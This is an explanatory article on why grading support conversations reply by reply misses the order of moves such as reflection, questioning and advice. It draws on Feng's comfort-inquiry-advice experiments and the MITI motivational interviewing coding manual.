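# Grading the order of conversational moves rather than single responses

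## What it means to grade the order of moves

In conversations meant to help someone, such as counselling sessions, support calls and chats with an AI system, the helper listens, asks, explains and suggests. Part of doing this well is doing it in the right order. A doctor who asks where it hurts before recommending a treatment does better than one who recommends first and asks afterwards, even if both use exactly the same words. People who grade such conversations, whether to train counsellors or to audit chatbots, often mark one reply at a time, which can leave the order out entirely. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, observed that most automated benchmarks score single responses to a fixed set of queries.

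Suppose a woman tells a helper that she has missed a promotion for the second time and has hardly slept since. In the first conversation, the helper answers, "Missing it a second time has really hurt." She says yes. The helper asks, "Have you talked to your manager about it?" She says not yet. The helper then suggests, "You could ask your manager for half an hour and find out what was missing." In the second conversation, the helper says the same three sentences in a different order. The helper starts by suggesting the half hour with her manager, and she says maybe. The helper then asks whether she has talked to her manager, and she again says not yet. The helper ends by saying that missing it a second time has really hurt.

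Each of those sentences makes one *move*, which is what a stretch of speech does in a conversation (some papers say "dialogue act"). The remark about hurt is a reflection, which gives back to the speaker what she said or meant. The other two are a question and a piece of advice. Lists of moves differ in how finely they divide speech. *CounselTraj* (2026), which describes a method for generating counselling dialogues, uses "reflection" only for utterances that give back feelings or inner meanings, and labels those that sum up the facts "paraphrase".

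A *turn* is everything one party says before the other speaks, and it may contain several moves. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts therapists' speech into ten moves and lets a single turn carry more than one label, because a therapist may reflect a patient's experience and ask for clarification in the same turn. *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions* (2020) explains that the international standard for annotating dialogue labels smaller "functional segments" rather than whole turns. If labels belong to whole turns, they don't show which move came first, so a reply that advises and then asks gets the same two labels as one that asks and then advises.

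A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of turns by both parties. A *turn-level score* is a grade for one turn, and a *dialogue-level score* is a single grade for a whole conversation.

### Adding up the marks of separate replies

Suppose a grader reads each of the helper's replies alone, with nothing around it, and gives the reflection 4 points, the question 3 and the advice 5. Write uₜ for the helper's reply number t and g(uₜ) for its mark. A conversation with n replies then scores

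S = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ) = Σ g(uₜ).

The first conversation gets 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 and the second gets 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. In general, reordering n replies only reorders their marks, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The same is true of the average, the lowest mark and the number of replies above a pass mark. A better grader would not change this, since the argument holds for every g that depends only on the words of the reply.

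*Deep Sets* (2017), a paper on machine learning with unordered inputs, shows that any function that can be written ρ(Σ φ(x)) ignores the order of its inputs. Here φ turns each input into a number, and ρ is applied to the total. For sets drawn from a countable collection, every function that ignores order can be written this way. The number of reflections in a session is such a sum, and so is the number of questions. Grading a session by the ratio of the two therefore ignores the order of the moves, even if the grader has the complete transcript.

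Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical feedback, uses the same arithmetic. The feedback on one step is the *reward*, and the *return* from a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation. With the marks above as rewards, the return from the second turn is 8 in the first conversation and 7 in the second. The return from the first turn is 12 in both, so training a program to maximise the total does not favour either order of these replies.

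A common variant discounts later rewards, for instance by a factor of 0.9 per turn. The first conversation then scores 4 + 2.7 + 4.05 = 10.75 and the second 5 + 2.7 + 3.24 = 10.94. Order now affects the total, but the wrong conversation scores higher, simply because it opens with the advice, which had the highest mark.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are some preferences among trajectories that no Markov reward function can express. The value of such a function depends, roughly, only on the current state and action. Whether it can reward the right order of moves therefore depends largely on what the state records. If the state holds only the latest message, the reward for advice cannot depend on whether a question came earlier, unless that message reveals it. Recording whether the helper has asked anything yet is enough to fix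 this particular case.

### Four windows

A grader who sees more than the reply can, in principle, score the same sentence differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Most grading uses one of four amounts of context. Below, xₜ is the user's message just before the reply uₜ.

| Window | What the grader receives | Form of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | One reply by the helper | g(uₜ) |
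| Reply with previous message | The user's last message and the reply | g(xₜ, uₜ) |
| Conversation so far | Everything up to and including the reply | g(x₁, u₁, …, xₜ, uₜ) |
| Finished conversation | The whole trajectory | G(x₁, u₁, …, xₙ, uₙ) |

The first three windows give turn-level scores and the last a dialogue-level score.

A grader who can see the previous message can tell that the helper in the second conversation answered an account of sleepless nights with a suggestion, and can take points off. The closing reflection also looks misplaced as an answer to "not yet". The two conversations' total scores may therefore differ. But the grader still can't see anything earlier. In the first conversation, the advice follows "not yet", so the grader can guess that the helper had asked something, but not what.

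A judge that sees the conversation so far no longer has to guess. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating multi-turn dialogues, formally requires this context, since the evaluator must be able to catch failures in which a response looks acceptable in isolation but the sequence of responses up to that point does not. Shuffling a dialogue's exchanges keeps the same turns but, as *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) points out, gives many of them a different history, so a score that depends on history can change. The judge in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) receives the earlier conversation, the current request, the reply and a profile of the user, and returns a score from 1 to 5.

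Grading a finished conversation also takes into account what happened after each turn and how long the conversation lasted. However, a single score for the whole conversation does not show which turns raised or lowered it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Some evaluators grade both individual replies and the whole conversation. For example, the procedure in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) grades each reply with the history so far, then grades the completed dialogue on several dimensions of quality.

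Raters can give identical replies different marks depending on how much of the earlier dialogue they see, and seeing all of it does not always make their marks more reliable. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers rate the same replies, taken from 40 conversations about choosing a film, with none, some or all of the earlier dialogue. Without it, raters judged more of the replies relevant, apparently because they lacked the evidence to fault them. Agreement on relevance, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.53 with no context to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. For usefulness, raters also read the user's next message, and agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.68 and then fell to 0.56 with the full dialogue. The study covered only film recommendations and did not vary the order of moves.

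### Precedence, adjacency and phase

"The right order" can mean at least three things, and each can be written as a condition on a sequence of labels. D stands for a disclosure, a message in which the user shares something personal about her trouble, and R, Q and A stand for the helper's reflection, question and advice. Without her short replies, the first conversation is D R Q A and the second is D A Q R.

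*Precedence* requires that one move not occur until another has occurred. "No advice before a question" means that every A in the sequence has a Q somewhere before it. A conversation without any advice passes automatically. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, the rule is written G(A → O Q), where G means "always" and O means "at some earlier point". *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015), from the field that compares records of business processes with rules, lists this pattern and a stricter version called "alternate precedence". Applied here, the stricter rule requires a new question before each new piece of advice, so one question at the start is not enough to allow repeated advice.

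*Adjacency* rules concern consecutive turns. "A reflection directly after a disclosure" means that whenever the user's turn is a disclosure (D), the next turn is a reflection (R). This is written G(D → X R), where X means "next". The converse rule is that every reflection must directly follow a disclosure. A helper who never reflects breaks the original rule but satisfies the converse.

Both patterns also appear outside counselling. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety rules for AI systems that act through software, gives the examples of a ban on data access without authentication and a requirement to verify the output immediately after every use of a tool. Programs can check some such rules during a conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a system that translates the messages of a conversation with a language model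 (the kind of program behind a chatbot) into true-or-false statements and tests rules about the past on that record.

*Phase* is looser and concerns how the mix of moves changes over a conversation, with mostly listening early and planning late. A grader could check this by requiring that more than half of the helper's moves in the first third be reflections or questions, and more than half in the last third be advice. These cut-offs are a choice. *A computational approach to measure the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy* instead divides sessions into fifths, and remarks that the sequencing of therapists' language has been poorly measured. Baldo and colleagues report a similar pattern in therapy sessions, where goal setting occurs mainly at the start and action planning increases throughout. Phase can also be a strict rule. The instructions for generating dialogues in *PSY-STEP*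 (2026) give the counsellor a fixed list of actions to follow in order, with repeats allowed but no skipping.

The three sentences from the example can be arranged in six orders. With one disclosure at the start and the marks from before, the results are as follows.

| Order of the helper's moves | Sum of isolated marks | Precedence: question before advice | Adjacency: reflection right after disclosure | Phase: listening first, advice last |
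|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Q A (first conversation) | 12 | pass | pass | pass |
| A Q R (second conversation) | 12 | fail | fail | fail |
| R A Q | 12 | fail | pass | fail |
| Q R A | 12 | pass | fail | pass |
| Q A R | 12 | pass | fail | fail |
| A R Q | 12 | fail | fail | fail |

In conversations this short, anything that passes on phase also passes on precedence. A longer conversation can pass on phase but fail on precedence. In the nine moves R A R, Q R Q, A A R, the first third is mostly listening and the last third is mostly advice, but the helper gives advice before asking anything.

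The rules also differ in how much of the conversation is needed to check them. For adjacency, the previous message is enough. Precedence requires the conversation so far, and a breach is final as soon as the advice arrives. Phase requires the finished conversation, because the end of the first third isn't known until then. Phase rules are also awkward to express in temporal logic. *SoK* notes that simple true-or-false temporal logic cannot add up numbers, so a limit on a rate needs a special encoding or a richer logic, and a rule about shares of moves has the same problem.

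Real instructions often mix the three. One prompt for an AI counsellor in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) tells the model to paraphrase the user's statement, wait, paraphrase the reply, wait again, and only then ask a question from a fixed list. Requiring the paraphrases before the question is a precedence rule. The prompt also has an adjacency rule, which is that the model must never ask two questions in a row. It forbids combining a paraphrase with a question in one turn, which keeps the labels simple.

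A label can itself record the order of moves. The coding scheme for motivational interviewing (a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change) in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) includes the label "Advise with Permission", for advice given after asking permission. A count of this label therefore carries information about order, but unless the request and the advice are in the same utterance, whoever assigns the label has to look at earlier utterances.

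### How far the checks can be trusted

Testing a precedence rule is trivial once the moves are labelled, so errors come from the labelling. Five licensed psychologists independently applied the ten moves of Baldo and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.71 for inquiry, 0.65 for the move that includes reflection, 0.59 for action planning and only 0.34 for challenging a client's belief. Grammar is a poor guide to which label applies. Asking whether a five-minute walk after dinner would be a realistic first step counts as action planning in this scheme, although it has the form of a question. If a labeller mistakes such an opening for inquiry, a helper who advised first will pass a rule that requires inquiry before advice.

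The alternative is to skip the labels and give the rule to an LLM judge, a language model that grades conversations from written instructions. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) did this with twelve rules for support dialogues, including one true precedence rule requiring the helper to ask about the client's situation before giving the first piece of advice. They wrote each rule in affirmative and negated forms with the same meaning, in both Korean and English, and gave them to six models. On the precedence rule, models from different companies agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1.00) for every version except the negated Korean one, where kappa was 0.45.

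Each of these figures comes from only twelve constructed dialogues, and Han and Kim call them unstable. They also measured agreement without any human verdicts, so all six judges could agree and still be wrong. In one error they describe, involving a rule about closing summaries, a model correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then returned the verdict "violated". It had found the evidence but inverted the negated rule. "Asks before advising" is therefore probably a safer wording for a judge than "does not advise before asking".

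### Order and content

The example conversations are artificial in that the advice is the same, word for word, whether or not the helper has asked anything. Real helpers use the answers they get. Suppose the helper asks the woman whether she has talked to her manager, and she replies that the manager left last month. A helper who asked before advising will now suggest talking to someone else, while one who advised first has already recommended half an hour with the former manager. If she rates the conversation where the helper asked first higher, she may be rating better advice, and the order may have mattered only because it gave the helper that information in time.

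This is the main confound in the subject, meaning that it varies along with the factor under study and could produce the result by itself. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998) explain in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* that therapists and clients continually adjust to each other, so an experimenter who changes one element of a conversation also changes others. For example, an interviewer told to ask fewer questions may leave more silence, which gives the client more room to talk. In experiments the paper cites, interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers of children referred for help, and drew out very similar amounts of information and feeling in different ways.

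Recorded sessions can also make a good order look harmful. A sensible counsellor may ask questions before giving advice when someone is very upset. If upset people also tend to do worse afterwards, late advice will correlate with poor results, and a researcher who looks only at that correlation will conclude that asking first does harm.

An experimenter can separate the effect of order from the effect of content in two ways. The first is to keep the wording of every move fixed and change only the order, as in the example. This isolates order but produces some odd conversations, and advice that ignores the answer just given may irritate people more than advice with no question before it. The second is to give both helpers the same information. Both learn beforehand that the manager has left and make the same well-informed suggestion, but only one asks first, so a difference in the ratings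 comes from the asking. Researchers who study advice have to choose between these methods before their results can show how order affects ratings.

What a grader should reward depends on the answer. If asking helps only because it improves the advice, a grader who marks the advice in light of the conversation so far already rewards the question, and an extra reward for asking first would mostly encourage pointless questions. A grader who reads only the advice can't credit even that improvement, because they can't know that the manager has left. But if people benefit from being asked whatever the advice turns out to be, marks for the advice won't reflect that benefit, however much of the conversation the grader reads, and the order needs a separate reward.

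## Experiments on comfort, questions and advice in different orders

Researchers studying recorded conversations noticed that advice goes better after some preparation, long before experiments tested the idea. They used conversation analysis, the close study of transcripts of real talk. *Dilemmas of advice* (Heritage and Sefi, 1992) examined how health visitors, British nurses who visit families at home, give advice to first-time mothers and how the mothers receive it. Ranzani (2024), in *Doing being a good parent in the pediatric clinic*, calls this the first groundbreaking work on advice in healthcare.

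People may react badly to unrequested advice and be less willing to follow it, according to Heritage and Sefi, as cited by Locher and Limberg (2012) in *Introduction to advice in discourse*. In *Advice giving*, a later paper also about nurses' visits to mothers, Heritage noted evidence that much of the nurses' advice may cause tension. Shaw and Hepburn (2014), in *Managing the moral implications of advice in informal interaction*, found a likely reason in phone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters. Someone who receives advice appears to know less than the person giving it, and may even appear to be at fault.

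*The perspective-display series and the delivery and receipt of diagnostic news* (Maynard, 1991) describes a way to prepare people for a diagnosis. The clinician first asks for the other person's view, then gives the diagnosis in a way that fits the answer. For example, a doctor might ask a patient what she makes of her symptoms and then present the diagnosis as partly confirming what she said. Bad news delivered this way is easier to understand, and the clinician and the other person at least appear to agree.

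Recordings show which order people used, but not how the same conversation would have gone in a different order. Locher and Limberg add that linguists don't usually find out whether people followed the advice.

### Comfort, inquiry, advice

Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, drew on both of these lines of work for her integrated model of advice giving. The model, usually abbreviated EPA, recommends emotional support first, then problem inquiry and analysis, then advice.

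Emotional support means expressions of sympathy, care or concern meant to relieve distress. It is broader than reflection because it includes reassurance and praise. Inquiry and analysis means asking how the person sees the problem and helping to identify its causes. The model's precedence rules forbid inquiry before emotional support, and advice before either.

Comfort comes first because it eases fear, sadness or anger and makes the rest of the conversation feel supportive. Feng gives two reasons for inquiry. The helper learns whether advice is needed and what would fit, and so avoids recommending something the person has already tried. Even if the helper learns nothing, the person also gets to show what they know and can do, which may offset the implication that they need instruction.

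In an early test, reported in Feng's dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, 220 Chinese and 431 American students read an imagined conversation with a friend and rated advice as more effective when it followed the model's order. Feng's first journal article on the model, *Testing an Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions* (2009), used European American participants and largely supported the model, but found no evidence that advice works better after inquiry than without it.

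### Eleven versions of one conversation

The 2014 experiment was larger, with 572 students from two American universities and 540 from a university in northern China. Each student read a transcript of a conversation between "you" and a friend, and imagined it had really happened. The problem was either a failed exam or a part-time job that paid too little.

Feng tested all six orders of comfort (E), inquiry (P) and advice (A), the four sequences that combine advice with only one of the other moves (EA, AE, PA and AP), and advice alone. Pairing each of these eleven sequences with each of the two problems gave 22 transcripts, and about 50 people read each one.

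In Feng's sample conversation, "you" have worked for a company for almost 13 months without a raise. The friend says your frustration is understandable and you deserve to be paid enough, then asks what people with your qualifications usually earn and what the company's policy on raises is. You answer that you have looked into it and are underpaid by industry standards. Finally, the friend advises you to make your case to your boss politely but firmly, and to think about leaving if that fails.

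Participants then rated eight items from 1 to 7. Five covered the quality of the advice and three covered their intention to follow it, such as "I would probably follow the advice I was given". Feng used the same advice in all eleven sequences, but participants saw the whole conversation, and their ratings differed between sequences. A grader who saw only the advice would have had to give all eleven the same mark.

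| Place of the move | Quality, by place of comfort | Quality, by place of inquiry | Intention, by place of comfort | Intention, by place of inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 5.74 | 5.76 | 5.31 | 5.28 |
| After the advice | 5.49 | 5.15 | 4.93 | 4.96 |
| Absent | 5.15 | 5.21 | 4.81 | 4.82 |
| Effect size (partial η²) | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to the other factors, and here it is between 2% and 5%. It covers all three rows, so it includes the effect of leaving a move out as well as the effect of changing its position. The difference between the first two rows shows the effect of order alone. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of around 1 point, so putting comfort before the advice rather than after it raised quality by about a quarter of a standard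 deviation and intention by about a third.

One of the figures for inquiry may be wrong. For all sequences that contain inquiry, Feng reports a mean quality of 5.77 among American participants and 5.37 among Chinese participants, or about 5.57 overall. Half of these sequences put inquiry before the advice and half put it after, so the two means in the table should also average about 5.57, but they average 5.46. The same check shows no discrepancy in the figures for comfort. If the mean of 5.76 for inquiry before the advice is correct, the mean for inquiry after it should be nearer 5.4 than 5.15, and the advantage of asking first falls from 0.6 points to just under 0.4.

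The groups also differ in how often inquiry comes before the advice. It does in two of the four sequences with comfort before the advice (EPA, EAP, PEA and EA), but in only one of the four with comfort after it (PAE, AEP, APE and AE). If the effects of the two moves simply add up, the first group would score higher by a quarter of the effect of asking before advising, even if the place of comfort made no difference. That quarter is 0.10 to 0.15 points of the observed 0.25-point difference in quality, but only 0.08 of the 0.38-point difference in intention, so the evidence for comforting first is stronger for intention.

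Feng expected Americans to value the preparatory moves more than Chinese participants would, but found no significant difference between the two countries in the effect of placing comfort before or after the advice. Americans did rate advice accompanied by comfort more highly (5.81 against 5.41). However, their mean rating across all sequences was also higher (5.72 against 5.25), so this doesn't show that comfort matters more to them, and the effect of order is a better test.

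### Comfort first or questions first

Feng directly compared only two sequences, EPA and PEA. The comparison tests whether comfort should come before inquiry. Both sequences contain the same three moves and end with advice, so in both the friend has already learned whatever they learn by asking when they give advice. Better information therefore can't explain a difference between them. The comparison doesn't test the rule against advice before a question, because both sequences obey it.

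EPA did better than PEA on both measures, but the printed means look mislabelled. Feng gives the quality of the advice as 5.68 for EPA and 5.14 for PEA, and the intention to follow it as 6.11 and 5.64. The intention ratings are higher than the quality ratings here, but lower in all her other results.

The pooled means point to the same mistake. The four orders that put comfort before advice (EPA, PEA, EAP and EA) have a mean quality of 5.74 and a mean intention of 5.31. If the printed figures for EPA and PEA were right, and the groups were about equal in size, EAP and EA would have to average 6.1 for quality, which is higher than EPA, and 4.7 for intention, which is lower than advice given without comfort. If the quality and intention labels are exchanged, so that EPA and PEA have quality means of 6.11 and 5.64 and intention means of 5.68 and 5.14, EAP and EA average about 5.6 for quality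 and 5.2 for intention. Those values fit the other results, so the labels were probably exchanged in print, though only the original data could confirm it.

With either labelling, EPA leads by 0.54 points on one measure and 0.47 on the other. Both leads are about half a standard deviation, larger than the pooled differences for comfort. Feng calls EPA's advantage over the alternatives relatively small.

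The cause of the advantage is less clear, because swapping comfort and inquiry changes both what comes right after the complaint and what comes right before the advice. People may dislike being questioned right after saying how frustrated they are. Or advice may sound better when it follows a discussion of the problem, as it does in EPA, than when it follows sympathy. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, which support different adjacency rules, the first about responding to distress and the second about introducing advice.

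In a follow-up experiment, *Explaining the Effectiveness of the Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions* again had participants read a conversation with a friend. It tested whether the position of each move affected responses by changing how much the friend seemed to respect "face", a person's desired public image. The position of comfort affected responses through perceived regard for positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of. Neither regard for face nor the sense that the conversation followed social norms explained the effect of the position of inquiry.

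### What identical advice leaves out

In real conversations, the order of moves tends to vary with their content, so Feng kept the wording of the advice fixed. Participants also rated the advice only after reading the whole conversation. If the wording of the inquiry was fixed too, participants had the same facts when they rated the advice, whether the inquiry came before or after it. Comparing the two positions is therefore a fairly clean test of order.

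The comparison with no inquiry is harder to interpret. In the sample conversation, the friend's questions reveal that "you" are underpaid by industry standards, which makes asking for a raise look more reasonable. People who read a version without inquiry never learn this. The friend also says during the inquiry that the company should give you a raise, so the inquiry includes some agreement as well as questions.

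Keeping the advice the same in every version removes most of the practical reason for asking questions. In the advice-only version, the friend asks nothing and still gives advice that suits the situation, because Feng wrote it to be good. Real friends who don't ask will sometimes give advice that doesn't fit, so the experiment probably underestimates the harm of advising without asking.

This may also explain why the 2009 study found no benefit from asking questions. If people ask mainly to improve their advice, asking should make little difference when the advice can't change. The 2014 result suggests that it makes some difference even then, but the later study's design doesn't show why the two results disagree.

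*Advice response theory*, a set of meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies), found that the content of advice affected people's intention to follow it more than it affected their ratings of its quality or their sense that it helped them cope. Politeness and the adviser's characteristics mattered more for those two outcomes. If asking improves the content of advice, asking should therefore have its largest effect on whether people act on the advice. In Feng's experiment, which kept the content fixed, inquiry had a smaller effect on intention (.02) than on ratings of quality (.04).

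### Imagined friends and real ones

Feng names several features of the experiment that may have made the advantage of EPA look smaller than it is. The advice was good, so ratings were high in every condition. The problems were fairly mild compared with losing a job or having cancer. And the advice was solicited, in the sense that "you" said you didn't know what to do. Preparation should matter more when nobody has asked for advice. *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics* (Lu, 2026) describes work by Riccioni and colleagues (2014), who found that people in close relationships react more positively to advice they explicitly asked for.

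How clearly the advice was solicited may also have varied with the order of moves. In the printed conversation, "you" mention early on that you have been debating what to do, but your clearest statement, that you don't know whether to ask for a raise now or wait, comes in your reply to the friend's comfort. If Feng moved the comfort and its reply together, people who read the advice first saw it before that statement. Comforting first could then have helped partly because the person had more or less asked for advice by the time it came.

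Other features of the design could have exaggerated the effect. Someone reading a conversation on a page can notice that the friend advised before asking, which someone in a real conversation might miss. People may also rate an imagined friend by what they think a good friend should do. All the participants were students, who tend to give more uniform answers than other adults. None of them had a real problem or had to decide whether to follow the advice.

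The experiment was also too small for fine comparisons among all eleven sequences. Feng estimated its power to detect small differences at .59, which means that when a small difference exists, a study like this would fail to get a significant result about four times in ten. For moderate differences, power was above .99. The experiment could therefore show that some arrangements do better than others, but it is weak evidence for a full ranking of the eleven.

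MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2019), in *Advice in Interaction*, studied real conversations instead. After talking with a friend, 165 advice recipients rated the quality of the advice, their intention to follow it, the friend's helpfulness and their satisfaction with the conversation. The researchers coded how much advice, planning, offering and requesting each conversation contained, and had hypotheses about both the amount and the placement of these behaviours. Advice, planning and requests all affected how people responded, in line with the theories behind the study.

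*Advice in Interaction* avoids most of the problems with imagined scenarios, but it brings back the confound that Feng removed. The friends chose when to advise and what to say, and those who waited until late in the conversation probably knew more by then and may also have been more patient listeners.

*The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes* (MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of 228 conversations between friends, suggests that comfort changes how people receive advice. The researchers coded how well the friend's emotional support acknowledged the other person's feelings. Better support led to better responses to the advice, because people saw the advice as more polite and thought more highly of its content. This fits the finding that the placement of comfort has its effect through regard for positive face. But the researchers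 measured how good the support was, not when it came, and friends who comfort well may also give better advice.

### Encouragement after the advice

If comfort before advice helps, encouragement afterwards might help too. *Advice Padded With Encouragement* reports two experiments on a model that adds a fourth move, esteem support (S), which aims to maintain or restore a person's confidence and good opinion of themselves. The experiments compared the proposed order, EPAS, which puts the encouragement last, with the original EPA and with EPSA, which puts the encouragement just before the advice.

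Comparing EPAS with EPA tests whether adding encouragement helps, while comparing it with EPSA tests only where to put the encouragement. The first experiment used 371 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and the second used 364 college students. EPAS didn't produce significantly higher ratings of the advice than the other two sequences in either experiment. In the second, it also didn't produce a significantly stronger intention to follow the advice.

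A non-significant result doesn't prove that the sequences are equally good, but two fairly large samples produced the same result. Esteem support may have added little. Feng counted it as part of emotional support in the 2014 experiment, so the opening move already included some praise. If the later experiments opened with similar comfort, participants in all three conditions had heard something encouraging before the advice.

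Lu's experiment shows that even one sentence of encouragement can matter when a reply contains little else. In the experiment, 180 people read a parent's Reddit post asking for advice about a family conflict, followed by one of four versions of a reply. One version opened by telling the writer that they were a great parent for caring so much about their son's feelings. Another opened with some background about the adviser, a third included both moves, and a fourth had neither. The choice of moves affected how warm and competent the adviser seemed and how practical and polite people found the advice, and these perceptions influenced whether people would follow it. However, no version moved the encouragement from the start of the reply to the end, so the differences show the effect of including a move, not of its position.

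## How motivational interviewing fidelity scores treat order

Motivational interviewing (MI), where researchers grade recordings of real sessions, has a rule similar to Feng's rule against advising too early. MI is for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking or smoking. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for it. Anything the client says in favour of changing is *change talk*, and anything against it is *sustain talk*.

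MI has four processes. Engaging builds a working relationship, focusing settles which change to talk about, evoking draws out the client's reasons for it, and planning works out how to do it. The order is loose, but practitioners care about it. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes evoking as a prerequisite for planning, which is a phase rule in the terms used earlier. A counsellor who starts planning with someone who hasn't yet found a reason to change has moved too soon.

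Giving information has its own sequence, called ask-offer-ask or elicit-provide-elicit. The counsellor asks what the client already knows, offers the information, and then asks what the client makes of it. For example, a counsellor would ask a pregnant client what she has heard about alcohol, tell her what doctors recommend, and then ask how that fits with her plans.

*Fidelity coding* means labelling and rating recorded sessions to see whether a counsellor practised motivational interviewing (MI) as intended. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI in veterinary practice, describes the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) as the most widely used standard for this. The latest version is 4.2.1.

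### From a recording to a score

In the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), the coder first learns the change goal, such as drinking less, and then listens to a random 20-minute segment of the session.

The coder gives the segment four global scores, each a whole number from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down:

- *Cultivating change talk* is about how actively the counsellor encourages the client's arguments for change.
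- *Softening sustain talk* is about whether the counsellor avoids dwelling on the arguments against it.
- *Partnership* is about treating the client as an equal who knows things the counsellor doesn't.
- *Empathy* is about the effort to understand the client's point of view.

The coder also tallies ten behaviours: giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, asking questions, simple reflections, complex reflections, affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy and confronting. A simple reflection adds little to what the client said, while a complex one adds meaning or emphasis. In one of the manual's examples, a client complains about a third speeding ticket in three months. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one.

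To make the tally, the coder divides the counsellor's speech into "volleys". A volley is a turn, except that a passing "yeah" from the client doesn't end it. Each volley contains one or more utterances, or complete thoughts, and each utterance gets at most one code. Each code counts only once per volley, so four questions in one volley count as one question. If a volley contains both a simple and a complex reflection, only the complex one counts. Greetings, "okay" and general sympathy get no code.

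Four summary scores have competence thresholds. The relational score is the average of partnership and empathy, and the technical score is the average of the other two global scores. The remaining two come from the tally:

reflection-to-question ratio = (simple + complex reflections) / questions

share of complex reflections = complex reflections / (simple + complex reflections)

| Summary score | Fair | Good |
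|---|---|---|
| Relational | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | 3 | 4 |
| Share of complex reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1:1 | 2:1 |

These thresholds rest on expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues explain that they set the relational thresholds higher than the technical ones because engaging is the foundation for evoking, although the printed thresholds differ only at the "fair" level. Their reason concerns what should come first, but the higher threshold only requires a higher score, which a counsellor can reach in any order. There are no thresholds for persuading or confronting.

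### A session run backwards

Suppose a man talks to a counsellor about drinking less, and the segment contains these six exchanges.

| What the client has just mentioned | The counsellor's reply | Code |
|---|---|---|
| His wife made him come | "You're here for her sake, not your own." | Complex reflection |
| He has six beers every Friday | "So about six on a Friday." | Simple reflection |
| He once tried to cut down | "What happened when you tried?" | Question |
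| He sleeps through his children's Saturday football | "You'd like to be there for them." | Complex reflection |
| He looks forward to Fridays | "What would Fridays be like if you drank less?" | Question |
| There is always beer in the fridge | "You should stop keeping beer in the house." | Persuade |

With three reflections and two questions, the ratio of reflections to questions is 3/2 = 1.5, which rates as fair. Two of the three reflections are complex, a share of 67%, which rates as good. If the exchanges ran from last to first, the counsellor would open by telling a stranger to get rid of his beer and end by reflecting on why he came. The ratio would still be 1.5 and the share still 67%, because both are calculated from counts that are the same in any order.

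Each reply has to stay with the remark it answers. If the counsellor brought up the children's football before the client had mentioned it, a coder couldn't call the sentence a reflection, because it wouldn't restate anything he had said.

But moving a sentence into a different turn can change the scores. If the counsellor says "So about six on a Friday" in the same turn as "You'd like to be there for them", the two reflections count as one complex reflection. The ratio falls to 2/2 = 1 and the share of complex reflections rises to 100%, although the counsellor has said the same words. Under the same rule, counsellors who end every turn with a question can never have a ratio above 1, because each turn counts as one question and at most one reflection.

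Within a turn, order matters in one case. A counsellor who says "You haven't returned to the store" and immediately asks whether the client is avoiding it may be scored only for a question, because the first sentence merely introduces the second. If the counsellor pauses and the client answers "Right" before the question comes, the first sentence counts as a reflection. This rule is meant to stop counsellors from getting credit for listening when they are only announcing a topic.

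### Permission before, during or after

Order matters more in the codes for advice. The manual contains the same story twice, about a counsellor who got a child to clean his room by rewarding him with stars on a chart. In one version, the counsellor announces some ideas and tells the story, which counts as persuading. In the other, the counsellor first asks whether the client would be interested, the client replies, "Anything that would help," and the same sentences count as persuading with permission.

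The client can also give permission by asking for the counsellor's opinion. Failing that, the counsellor can phrase the advice so that the client is free to ignore it. Permission may last for several minutes, so the counsellor need not ask again before every suggestion. It can lapse if the counsellor changes the subject, becomes more directive, adds a lot of new content or starts prescribing a plan.

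But permission may come before, during or after the persuasion, as long as it is close in time. In another example, a clinician recommends switching to injected insulin, then adds that the patient may not be willing to consider it and invites the patient's thoughts. This also counts as persuading with permission. The code therefore records that permission and advice were close together, but not which came first.

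A counsellor can also ask permission without finding out about the problem. One who opens with "May I make a suggestion?" and recommends a treatment programme in the first minute has permission, but knows nothing about the client. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists offering solutions before adequately reflecting on the client's experience among clinically inappropriate behaviours, but the MITI tally has no code for it.

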